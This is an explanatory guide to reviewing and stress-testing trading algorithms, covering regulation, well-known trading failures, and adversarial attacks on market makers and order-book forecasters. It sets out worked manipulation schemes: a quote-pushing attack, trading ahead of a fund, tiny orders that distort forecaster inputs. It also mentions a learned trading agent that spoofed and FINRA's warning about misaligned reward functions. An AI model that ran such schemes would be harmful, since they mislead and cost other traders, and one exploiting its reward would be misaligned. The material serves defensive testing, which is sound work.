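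The reviewer then reads the orders from the highest-scoring episodes, which are single simulated runs, such as a trading day. Suppose the program exploits a loophole on 10 of 1,000 simulated days. A random sample of 20 days has only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them. If the loophole raises scores enough to put those days in the top 20, a reviewer who reads the top 20 will see all ten. The 20 lowest-scoring days are also worth reading, because some schemes lose a lot of money, as Byrd's learned spoofer occasionally did.

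For each of these days, the reviewer works out where the profit came from and who lost the money. An unusually high score is a reason for suspicion. Byrd's unrestricted learner earned over a hundred times as much as an honest rule in the same market, and anyone comparing the two should have asked how it made the money.

### Recording dissent

The lot-size error is easy to deal with because nobody will defend it. The reviewer refuses approval, the developers correct the code, and the reviewer repeats the whole search on the new version.

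Other findings are matters of judgement, such as whether a charge of 50 cents is high enough when the order is a hedge. If the reviewer and the head of execution disagree, the record should contain the objection in the reviewer's own words, the evidence, the reply, the name of the person who decided, and the date the decision expires. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception easily becomes permanent. The record should also go to someone outside the dispute, such as internal audit. At AXA Rosenberg, a record that only the system's designer could read would have achieved nothing, because he was concealing the error.

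### Binding rules in the EU and the UK

RTS 6 is law in both places. It binds investment firms that trade algorithmically and, according to ESMA, some members of trading venues that don't need authorisation as investment firms. A fund that trades through its broker's direct connection may fall outside the rules. If such a fund isn't an investment firm, ESMA considers the broker solely responsible for compliance, even though the broker has probably never seen the objective of the fund's algorithm.

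The European Commission requires a firm to have a clear method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying it or substantially updating it. The method has to ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", obeys the venue's rules, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm also has to run conformance tests, which check that the program and the venue exchange orders and data correctly.

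The testing requirements exempt a program that only decides what to buy or sell, provided people execute the orders without automation. The European Commission bases this exemption on how much an algorithm can disturb the market, which makes sense for a rule about orderly trading. But a program that picks a fund's positions can harm the fund's clients more than an execution algorithm can, and a firm can avoid the tests by having a trader execute the program's orders by hand.

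Once a year, the firm has to review its systems, algorithms and strategies and write a validation report. The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff, internal audit checks it if the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. It also has to record what each material software change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

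The yearly stress tests mainly measure capacity. The firm takes the highest message volume and the highest trading volume of the past six months and tests its systems at twice those levels. A fund that sells insurance against a market crash could pass easily, because the tests check whether the software can process the trades, not whether the strategy is sound. The European Commission also mentions "market stresses" in the same article, so a supervisor could ask for more, but the two tests it specifies both concern volume.

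The UK text of RTS 6 last changed on 23 October 2025, when the PRA's *The Technical Standards (Revocation of MiFID Org Regulation) (Consequential Amendments) Instrument 2025* (2025) amended the article on yearly validation because the UK was revoking a related regulation. Larger reforms of UK trading rules are under way, and comments on the FCA's *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026) close on 16 October 2026. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the proposals would move provisions of RTS 1 and RTS 7 into the FCA's rules and abolish RTS 8. The summary doesn't list RTS 6 among the affected standards, so the present text remains the one for UK firms to work from for now.

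### Supervisors' guidance and findings

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 isn't binding, and supervisors can depart from it without explaining why, but it contains the wording closest to the subject of an objective review. ESMA defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective", and gives market making, arbitrage and execution optimisation as examples of objectives. These examples only name activities, and two market makers can have different formulas, one that leads to honest quotes and one that leads to spoofing.

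The briefing is more useful on changes to an algorithm. ESMA treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk as material, and says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm treats only changes above 15 per cent as material, and a developer lowers a market maker's inventory penalty by 10 per cent every month. No single change triggers a review, but after a year the penalty is at 28 per cent of its original value. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, a weaker inventory penalty made spoofing more profitable. The firm could catch the cumulative change by comparing each new version with the last one that went through a full review, rather than with last month's. The PRA gives a related warning against splitting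 a significant change into smaller ones that get easier tests.

ESMA expects supervisors to check how firms address AI in their yearly validation, and it wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act adds little to this because it doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

The expectations in the PRA's statement aren't law, but they go further than RTS 6. Each algorithm needs an owner and a document that describes its strategy and controls in terms its overseers can understand. Staff independent of the developers should review these documents at least once a year. Any variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, counts as a new algorithm and needs its own tests and approval.

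The FCA's review of ten firms in August 2025 created no new requirements, but it shows what firms do in practice. Its most relevant finding is that some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked, and considered conduct risks such as market abuse more thoroughly after trading than during testing. Surveillance after the trade can catch a program that spoofs, but by then the program has already misled other traders. The FCA wants firms to consider conduct throughout development and testing. It also found that some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. Some firms did check for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which is a sensible defence against the slow drift described above.

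The follow-up was fairly light. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a request for information, the FCA reported that it had asked two firms for attestations (formal assurances of progress) and had made no further data requests since the review.

### The United States

The main binding US rule is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers that have access to a trading venue or give it to their customers. They must have controls that stop orders above preset credit or capital limits, block orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes, and prevent duplicate orders. The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year, and have its chief executive certify them. The rule covers orders from algorithms and from people in the same way, and it doesn't address why an algorithm sent an order.

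Of the regulatory texts discussed here, the yearly oversight report from FINRA (2025), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, contains the clearest reference to reward misspecification. FINRA warns that "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" could lead an AI agent to make decisions that hurt investors, firms or markets. But it states that the report creates no new requirements. It suggests monitoring agents' access to systems, keeping people involved, tracking agents' actions and restricting their behaviour, but doesn't list reviewing the reward function among these measures.

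In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which banks had based their independent model reviews. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, adds that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The agencies planned to ask for views on banks' use of AI, but until they publish something further, this guidance doesn't cover how a bank should review a language model that trades.

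Even for conventional systems, the guidance is poorly suited to reviewing an objective. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates, but not simple rules without such theory. In a mean-variance formula, the forecasts of return and variance are estimates, so a bank would validate them, but the constant λ, the investor's aversion to risk, is a choice. The instruction behind the sell program of May 2010, to sell 9 per cent of recent volume, would probably count as a simple rule and fall outside the guidance.

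Industry guidance has the same limitation. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), set up to improve conduct in wholesale markets, applied model risk management to trading algorithms in a *Statement of Good Practice* (2024). The statement defines a model's output as incorrect if it is inaccurate or undesired compared with the design objectives and intended uses. The model is therefore judged against its design objective, and a firm could follow the guidance without asking whether that objective is a good one. The statement also relies partly on SR 11-7, so firms that use it should check which references still hold. The PRA's separate model risk principles for UK banks have been in effect since May 2024, and FMSB notes that they also cover models inside trading algorithms.

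### Whether any rule requires a review of the objective

None of these texts expressly requires anyone to compare the formula a trading system optimises with what its owners want.

| Text | Status | Closest it comes to the objective |
|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | Law in the EU and UK | Testing must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended manner |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | US law for brokers | Limits on orders, whatever their purpose |
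| PRA, SS5/18 | Supervisory expectation | A document on each algorithm's strategy, which independent staff review |
| ESMA briefing | Non-binding | A strategy pursues "a defined trading objective" |
| FCA review | Findings and good practice | An inventory that describes each algorithm's intended behaviour |
| FINRA report | No new requirements | A warning about poorly designed reward functions |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Not enforceable | Validation of models that produce estimates |

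RTS 6 arguably requires such a review indirectly. A firm can't test for unintended behaviour unless it knows what it intended, and it can hardly rule such behaviour out without knowing what the system maximises. A supervisor who takes this view can act on it under Article 17(2) of MiFID II, the directive that RTS 6 supplements, which lets supervisors demand a description of a firm's strategies and details of their parameters and limits.

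The argument has a weak point, because a firm can meet the requirement by testing behaviour alone. It could describe the algorithm as "market making", run it through some stressed days, see nothing odd and approve it. The developers of the fund's execution algorithm could have done this in good faith with the lot-size error still in the code. The indirect reading is probably better for a firm to adopt, but assuming that every supervisor shares it would be risky. Regulators could easily remove the doubt by requiring the yearly validation report to state each algorithm's objective and name the person who checked it against the code.

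### Three failures and what a review would have caught

Knight Capital, Citigroup and Two Sigma had well-documented failures of automated trading, and none of them began with a badly specified objective. This should lower expectations of what reviewing the objective can prevent. But these three failures are weak evidence that bad objectives are rare, because regulators bring cases over breaches of existing rules, and no rule expressly covers the objective.

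Knight Capital's loss of more than 460 million dollars began with a faulty software release. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the firm was updating its order router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a switch that had activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth. The function no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending child orders. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers.

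Reviewing the new code's objective would not have revealed the problem at Knight, because a different program lost the money. A second technician comparing the software on all eight servers would have found the problem in minutes, but Knight had no written procedure requiring this check. Continuously comparing child orders with their parent order, as ESMA now expects, would have limited the damage. A review therefore needs to cover what is running as well as what somebody approved.

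On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth 58 million dollars but entered the figure in the wrong field and created a basket worth 444 billion. The FCA and PRA, which fined the firm a total of about 62 million pounds in 2024, reported that the trader overrode a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Citigroup's controls blocked 255 billion dollars of the basket, but the remaining 189 billion went to an execution algorithm to sell in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices fell briefly across Europe. ESMA responded to this crash with the work on pre-trade controls that led to its 2026 briefing.

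The algorithm did what it was instructed to do and, like the formula of Almgren and Chriss, took the order as given. A reviewer who checked only the objective would have approved the algorithm. Following up on what the objective left out might have exposed the weakness. If a statement records that the algorithm doesn't judge whether an order is sensible, the reviewer should find out what does, and test it with an absurd order. Here, that test would have shown that a trader could dismiss the warnings and that no control rejected the whole basket.

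At Two Sigma, the unauthorised changes were made to models the firm had already approved. The charges against Jian Wu remain allegations, but the SEC had already settled with the firm in January 2025. According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma's staff recognised by March 2019 that weaknesses in certain models could harm clients' returns. Many employees could change a database of model parameters without approval. The firm didn't fix the problem until August 2023. It paid 90 million dollars in penalties and repaid its clients, without admitting or denying the findings.

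The SEC based its case partly on the firm's fiduciary duty, an investment adviser's general obligation to act in its clients' interest. A US adviser can therefore be liable for neglecting its models even though no rule specifies how to review them.

A one-off review of the objective would have missed the changes at Two Sigma because they came afterwards. Employees had found the weakness that allowed the changes, but the firm left it open for more than four years. It had no procedure requiring a named person to respond to their warning by either restricting access to the database or signing for the risk of leaving it open.

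## What makes an input distribution adversarial

The failures at Knight Capital, Citigroup and Two Sigma all started inside the firm, but outsiders can cause failures too. A trader who works out how a program reacts to certain orders can send those orders to profit from the reaction.

### A market maker that moves its prices too easily

Suppose a market maker's program bids $9.98 for a share and asks $10.00. Whenever a trader buys from it, the program raises both prices by a cent, and whenever a trader sells to it, the program lowers both by a cent, whatever the size of the trade. The idea is reasonable, because buyers sometimes know good news before the market maker does.

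A trader buys 5,000 shares at 10.00, which raises the ask to 10.01. The trader then makes nine purchases of 100 shares each, paying a cent more every time. The bid is now 10.08, and the trader can sell everything at that price if the program will buy that many shares at once.

| Step | Shares | Price | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large purchase | 5,000 | 10.00 | −50,000 |
| Nine small purchases | 900 | 10.01 to 10.09 | −9,045 |
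| One sale | 5,900 | 10.08 | +59,472 |
| Gain | | | 427 |

If the large purchase is for N shares and n purchases of m shares follow, the gain is

N × [(n + 1)s − w] + nm × [(n + 1)s / 2 − w]

where s is the step of one cent and w the spread of two cents. The first term comes to 400 dollars and the second to 27, so the small purchases matter mainly because they raise the price of the large block. With only one small purchase the trader would lose a dollar, and with two the trader would gain 49.

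Simulated customers who trade at random would almost never reveal this flaw. Suppose each customer is equally likely to buy or sell, and one order in 20 is large. The chance that eleven orders in a row consist of a large purchase, nine small purchases and a large sale is about 1 in 1.3 million. At 200 orders a day, this sequence would occur about once in 26 years, and a single loss of 427 dollars would be too small to notice in the average. Doubling the message volume, as in the RTS 6 capacity test, wouldn't help because the program processes each of these orders exactly as its developers intended.

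Making the price step depend on trade size only partly fixes the problem. If the program raises its prices by a cent for every 5,000 shares bought, the same trades lose 68 dollars. But a trader with more money can still buy 20,000 shares in four blocks, sell them all at 10.02 and gain 100 dollars, as long as the program buys them back at a single price. To prevent this, the developers also have to make the program lower its prices by a cent for every 5,000 shares it buys back. The trader then loses 50 dollars on each block.

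### The definition and its neighbours

An input distribution describes which inputs a system may receive and how often. It is adversarial if someone has shaped it because of how the system will react, and profits from that reaction. One check is whether the person would do the same if the system were switched off. In this scheme, nobody would pay 10.09 for 100 shares unless a program were about to raise its bid.

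Adversarial inputs can be real, like the purchases in the example, which the trader paid for. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the conduct is illegal, which a court may take years to decide.

Other unusual inputs can cause similar losses but need different tests.

| Source | Example | Chosen for the system's reaction? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data error | A price of 1.00 instead of 100 | No | Feed in missing, late and absurd values |
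| Historical stress period | 6 May 2010 | No | Replay the day |
| Change of market regime | Spreads stay wide after a large market maker leaves | No | Use periods unlike the training data |
| Own market impact | The fund's buying raises the price | No | Use a simulator that responds to orders |
| Adversarial inputs | Ten purchases made to lift a bid | Yes | Search for actions that would pay an attacker |

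Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Taking Over the Stock Market* that data errors are common in fast trading, and some systems filter out abnormal changes before they reach the model. An attacker who knows about the filter will keep each change small enough to pass. A filter's success against errors is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe from attack.

Unlike a stress period or a new regime, which can be severe, an attacker adapts to the system. After a firm fixes one weakness, an attacker looks for another, while a replay of May 2010 still contains the same prices. An attacker can also wait for a stressed day, when few other orders limit its effect on prices.

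A trading system's own market impact is easy to confuse with an attack, because in both cases prices respond to what the system does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) shows an order for 100 Amazon shares in June 2012 pushing up the price within a second. This can happen without anyone acting against the buyer. But someone who can predict the next order can exploit the impact by buying just before that order.

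Researchers also use "adversarial" more loosely. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) trains a trading program against a second program that changes macroeconomic conditions to worsen its performance. This can expose weak spots, but no trader can set interest rates to profit from a fund's reaction.

### Averages, worst cases and searches

Let J(π, x) be the score that policy π earns on input x, with higher scores better. A backtest on N past days estimates the average:

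average score = (1 / N) × [J(π, x₁) + … + J(π, x_N)]

Like the crash missing from strategy B's backtest, an input that never occurred in those days has no weight.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe two alternatives to trusting one estimated distribution. Robust optimisation prepares for the single worst input in a set, which can make a system far too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for the worst average over a set 𝒫 of permitted distributions:

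robust score = min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[J(π, x)]

If 𝒫 contains only the past data, this is just the backtest. As the set grows, the score can only fall.

A red team searches over actions instead:

attack score = min over a in A, with c(a) ≤ B, of E[J(π, x(a, π))]

A is the set of actions open to an attacker, c(a) is the cost of action a, and B is the attacker's budget. The inputs x(a, π) depend on both the action a and the policy π because market participants respond to each other in turn. In the quoting example, the trader's sixth price exists only because the program reacted to the fifth purchase. A tester who fixes a list of prices in advance can't reproduce this interaction.

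### A statistical neighbourhood or a list of actions

The results of a robust test depend mostly on which distributions are in the set. A common choice is every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the past data. This distance measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a fund has 100 past daily returns that average 0.05 per cent, and a tester allows a distance of 0.02 percentage points. The tester can then lower every day's return by 0.02 points or a single day's return by 2 points. Either change reduces the average to 0.03 per cent. The method is convenient because a single number sets the width of the neighbourhood. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that for many loss functions the search for the worst case reduces to a finite convex problem,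 which standard software handles well.

But the ordinary Wasserstein distance ignores when information arrives. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will cost either 110 or 90 in two days, with equal chances. In one model, tomorrow's price is 100 in both cases. In another, it is 100.01 before a rise and 99.99 before a fall. The models differ by only a cent, but in the second, anyone who sees tomorrow's price knows what will follow. *Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Bartl and colleagues, 2019) shows that models close in the ordinary distance can lead to completely different hedging strategies, and it uses an adapted distance that takes the order of events into account. The quoting attack also depends on the order of events, so anyone comparing only the distribution of prices would see an ordinary ten-cent rise.

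The neighbourhood also contains changes that nobody could bring about. In Ma and Huang's example, a symmetric set that allows for a price rise after a large purchase must also allow for an equally large fall, which is implausible. They address this by stretching the set in the direction the program's own trades push prices. This improved the Sharpe ratio in their experiments, though they say it can't rule out excessive caution.

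Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, used a related type of neighbourhood to train a market-making program to maximise its expected final wealth minus a penalty for inventory. They separated how much uncertainty the program allows for from how conservatively it responds, and found that conservatism had a much larger effect on its behaviour. Robustness improved performance in liquid markets, but in illiquid ones too much robustness could reduce profit because the program traded less. The method protects against wrong estimates of how the market behaves, but it offers no specific protection against a trader who studies the quotes, because the model does not include strategic competitors.

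A set of feasible market actions has the opposite strengths. It might contain every sequence of up to 20 orders that a person could send through an ordinary brokerage account with $60,000. That set includes the quoting attack but excludes an equally large random change to every price. When the search succeeds, the developers get a list of orders they can replay against the corrected version.

However, the search can't find an attack that uses an action nobody listed, such as publishing a false news story. It also misses losses that no one causes on purpose, such as those from a change of market regime. A firm therefore needs both kinds of test. For a market maker in thinly traded shares, the search over actions should probably get the first day of work, because in those shares a few orders can move the price and general caution costs the most.

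### What the attacker knows, can do, can spend and wants

A threat model specifies these four things, and an attack test means little without one. Nehemya and colleagues consider an intruder who alters the data on its way to one trading program, a dishonest broker who alters the data for all its customers, and someone who alters an honest broker's data. These attackers are much more powerful than the trader in the quoting example.

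| | Intruder in the data feed | Trader with a brokerage account |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The whole model at first; in later tests, much less | How the program reacted to earlier trades |
| Can do | Change the prices the program receives | Buy and sell at the prices on offer |
| Main limit | Large changes could alert a filter or a regulator | Capital, fees and other traders |
| Wants | Financial or personal gain | Trading profit |

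A firm could protect itself against the intruder by securing and cross-checking its data feed, but this wouldn't protect it against the trader, whose purchases appear correctly in every feed.

Most research on adversarial inputs limits the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this makes little sense for data such as financial transactions. A fraudster doesn't care whether a change from 200 to 2,000 dollars is noticeable, as long as it gets past the detector and pays. They define an attack's utility as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead if

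g(a) − c(a) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit worth the trouble.

In the quoting example, a commission of 0.1 per cent on each trade would reduce the gain from 427 to about 308 dollars, and a commission above 0.36 per cent would eliminate it. The trader also risks losing 163 dollars if other traders push the bid back to 9.98 before the sale. Ignoring commission, the attack is still profitable on average if it works more than about 28 per cent of the time.

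The attacker's gain should include profits made anywhere. A trader might lose money moving a share price and earn much more on an option whose value depends on it, so a search that counts only the trades in the share would wrongly dismiss the attack. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that withstands attackers with those costs also withstands attackers with higher ones. A tester who is unsure of the costs should therefore assume they are low.

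They also found that defences that treat all attacks as equally important can leave a system more exposed to attackers who care about some attacks much more than others. This gives a trading firm a reason to begin with the largest positions and orders. The profit condition leaves out saboteurs, who may be willing to lose money to harm a rival. A firm concerned about sabotage can set τ below zero.

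### Scoring attacks by the intended objective

After an attack, the tester has to decide how much harm it did. The score the system already computes can miss some of that harm because it has the same gaps as the coded objective.

The invented fund's execution algorithm measures cost from the mid-price at the start of the order. Suppose a trader has noticed that the fund buys every morning at ten. Just before ten, the trader buys shares, pushing the mid-price from 100.25 to 101.25, and waits to sell to the fund. The fund buys its 1,000 shares at 101.50. According to the coded objective, the order cost 250 dollars, the same as on a quiet day. Measured from the price before the trader bought, it cost 1,250 dollars. A red team that used the coded objective to score the attack would report that it had failed.

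The tester therefore needs a measure based on the intended objective and computed outside the system. Here it could be the fund's total cost compared with its cost in the same run without the attacker. Some intended results, such as not misleading other traders, aren't measured in money, so the tester has to check them separately.

Nehemya and colleagues score their attacks by the fooling rate, the percentage of inputs on which the model predicts the price direction the attacker chose. The fooling rate suits a study of prediction models, but it doesn't measure losses. A fund may lose less if its model is fooled in most quiet minutes than if the model is fooled once while the fund holds a large position.

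A red team can also use the gaps in the coded objective to decide where to attack. It can take most of its first attacks directly from the fund's objective statement.

| Entry in the objective statement | Attack to try |
|---|---|
| Leaves out any price trend during the order | Raise the price a little before each child order |
| Assumes nobody trades ahead of the program | Buy just before the order starts and sell to the fund |
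| Assumes sellers refill the book within five minutes | Buy up the refilled orders and offer them at a higher price |
| Caps trading at 10 per cent of others' recent volume | Inflate the volume so that the program buys faster |
| Pauses if the price moves 2 per cent | Move the price 2 per cent to stop the fund from completing a hedge |

The last two attacks use safety limits against the fund. An attack on the volume cap would exploit the same weakness that the 2010 sell program had, which was that it sold faster as volume rose. The statement should stay confidential because it would be just as useful to an outsider.

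### Two day traders and Timber Hill's algorithm

The quoting example is a simplified version of a real case. The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) describes how two day traders who didn't know each other found the same weakness in a program run by Timber Hill, a broker that specialised in automated trading. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* names them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

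Timber Hill's program made markets in three thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. After each trade it moved both its bid and its ask, no matter how many shares had changed hands or whether the trade had used up its whole order. The two traders bought a fairly large block, made several small purchases to push the prices up, and sold everything back, usually within minutes. They also did the reverse, starting with a sale. Unlike the program in the simple example, this one lowered its bid as they sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first. The scheme could fail if other traders interrupted it, and they sometimes lost money.

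They needed neither the code nor inside information. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

The charges covered 72 instances between November 2007 and March 2008. One trader made 243,000 kroner from 42 of them and the other about 156,000 from 30, before commission. Each trader's gains averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per instance, small enough to stay below most loss limits. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. In *Robotsaken*, a talk on the exchange's investigation, Kjøde (2010) reports that three member firms took part in every case and usually accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the volume.

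In October 2010 Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecutors appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban. The small purchases gave a false impression of demand for the shares and produced an artificial price. But the majority applied an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish. It gave weight to expert evidence that market participants accepted such trading, and to the trades' openness and limited potential for harm. It also reasoned that a firm that automates its trading may knowingly accept some losses to clever counterparties. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading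 opinion, reached her conclusion with doubt.

Judge Tønder, for the minority, saw no legitimate purpose in creating a false price only to profit from it. He rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad human trader, because a person would soon notice the losses and stop, whereas the program kept making the same mistake for months. He also noted that the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares affected the bank's products. A test scored only on Timber Hill's profit would not have measured that harm.

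The ruling didn't give traders general permission to manipulate programs. A month later, the prosecutor in the case raised that question in a talk, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), and pointed to the majority's doubt, the need to judge each case on its facts and a new EU regulation then in preparation. But the case shows that the threat of prosecution may not deter an attacker, even when every judge finds that the trades match the legal description of manipulation. A tester who leaves an action out of the threat model because it is probably illegal is relying on a deterrent that did not protect Timber Hill.

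## Testing against manipulated prices and order books

The two Norwegian day traders found the weakness in Timber Hill's program by trading against it. A firm can look for such weaknesses before its system goes live by running it against an attacking program in a simulated market. This works for any system that takes numbers as input, such as prices, trades or the volumes in the order book.

### The test, step by step

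Suppose the invented fund buys a forecasting model that uses the order book to predict whether the mid-price will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. When the model predicts a rise, the execution algorithm buys sooner. Anyone who can make the model falsely predict a rise could sell shares to the fund at a higher price.

The tester starts by defining a threat model. For example, the attacker might be a trader with $100,000 who can place and cancel orders at the ten best prices on each side of the order book, but can't see the fund's code or alter its data feed.

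The simulator has to keep an attacker's order in the book until somebody fills it or the attacker cancels it, because the forecaster may read it hundreds of times before then. Other traders in the simulation also have to react to the order, which recorded traders in a historical replay can't do.

Testers therefore often fill the market with simple artificial traders. *Get Real* (2019), a study of how realistic such markets are, uses four types. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book. Belief-learning traders study recent orders to estimate how likely an order at a given price is to fill. Momentum traders buy when the average of the last 20 mid-prices is above the average of the last 50, and market makers renew their quotes every ten seconds. Open-source simulators such as ABIDES and PyMarketSim let a firm set up such a population without writing its own exchange.

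Another option is to train one model on historical data to generate all other traders' orders. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) criticises an earlier model of this kind for producing only new limit orders, which make up about half of all trading actions. Simulated traders in such a market can't cancel their quotes when the price moves, even though an attacker may be trying to make them do so.

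The tester then searches for damaging orders. If the tester has the forecaster's code, a program can calculate how a small change in the size of each order would affect the forecaster's error. It adjusts the orders to increase the error, rounds them to whole shares, and repeats this until the forecast changes or the budget runs out. Without the code, the tester can use random search, a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning. In both cases, the tester should also try random orders with at least the same budget. If these do as much damage, the forecaster is unstable even when nobody is attacking it.

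The simulator has to let the attacker's fake orders fill and count the resulting losses. Suppose the attacker wants to sell 200 shares and posts a fake buy order for 5,000, which raises the price by 5 cents and earns an extra $10 on the sale. If the fake order fills just before the price drops by 20 cents, the attacker loses $1,000. The attack loses money on average if this happens more than about one time in a hundred, but a simulator that never fills fake orders would show a profit every time.

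Finally, the tester fixes the sequence of orders and runs it on days that the search didn't use. A search with access to a whole day's data may place an order at 10:00 because of what happens at 10:01, which no real attacker could know at the time.

### Early attacks on forecasting models

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues carried out most of these steps, using timed orders in a replayed order book. Nehemya and colleagues instead altered the prices in a data feed. In *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021), Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues added tiny orders at prices that had no other orders.

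| | Timed orders | Altered data feed | Tiny orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, September and October 2019 | One-minute prices of large US companies, September 2017 to February 2018 | Order books of five Helsinki shares over ten days |
| Models | One linear model, two neural networks | Three neural networks | Five, from linear to deep |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model and the future at first, later neither | The model at first, later only a similar one | How the program arranges its input |
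| Size of the change | For the network below, orders worth about $24,000, or 0.4% of the shares in the book | About 0.02% of the share price | The smallest permitted order at each empty price |
| Effect | One network's accuracy on Ford fell from 36.6% to 7.2% | The models predicted a rise more than 92% of the time | The worst-hit model's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 51.4% |

The forecasters that Goldblum and colleagues attacked used one minute of order book data to predict whether the average price, weighted by the number of shares at each price, would rise or fall ten seconds later. On Ford, orders optimised for the attack reduced one network's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while random orders worth more than 2 million dollars reduced it by only 3.4. Nvidia was much harder to attack, and no model lost more than about 8 points. Its shares cost about 180 dollars, compared with 9 for Ford,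 so orders in whole shares could be adjusted less finely.

In this version, the attacker knew the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data in advance. Goldblum and colleagues then removed these advantages by computing one fixed sequence of orders on past days with a substitute model, and running it on later days against a different model. With Ford, a sequence computed on one neural network changed 40 per cent of another network's correct predictions to the answer the attacker wanted, but only 12 per cent of the linear model's. These percentages exclude cases where the attacker's answer was the correct one.

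The fixed sequence is a much more realistic threat, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The forecasters were right only 34 to 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, so many of their predictions were probably narrow enough for a small change to reverse. The study also measured only false predictions, not the attacker's profit or a fund's losses.

Nehemya and colleagues computed each perturbation for one stock from three days of data and tested it over the following six weeks. On IBM and Apple, perturbations computed for one model made the others predict a rise 93 to 95 per cent of the time, probably in large part because the models shared the code that prepares their inputs. Prices rose in half of the test cases, so predicting a rise nearly every time cut the models' accuracy from about two-thirds to about half. The perturbation is about 2 cents on a 100-dollar share.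 A trader without access to the data feed would have to move the market price by the right few cents minute after minute, so the result is more relevant to data security than to market manipulation.

The attack by Wu and colleagues requires little money and no break-in. Many forecasters read a fixed number of occupied price levels on each side of the book. Suppose the fund's forecaster reads three. In the order book used throughout, those levels on the sell side hold 200, 300 and 600 shares, at 100.50, 100.60 and 100.70. An attacker now offers one share at 100.51 and another at 100.52, worth about 201 dollars in total. The three best levels then hold 200, 1 and 1 shares, and the 900 shares behind them disappear from the input. Volume imbalance over three levels jumps from 0.02, which is nearly balanced, to 0.70, which looks like strong demand.

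Wu and colleagues didn't tailor these orders to any model. Their most accurate forecaster with this kind of input, DeepLOB, also lost the most accuracy. A firm that chooses its forecaster only by accuracy on ordinary days could therefore pick the one that is easiest to mislead. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could profit from the forecasting errors.

*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) presents a model that predicts the distribution of price moves after somebody places a limit order, and shows how the prediction changes with the order's size and distance from the current price. The paper then considers a manipulator who uses a large fake order to get a better price on a trade. A tester could use such a model to rank possible fake orders and try the most promising first.

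### Simulated markets with a spoofer

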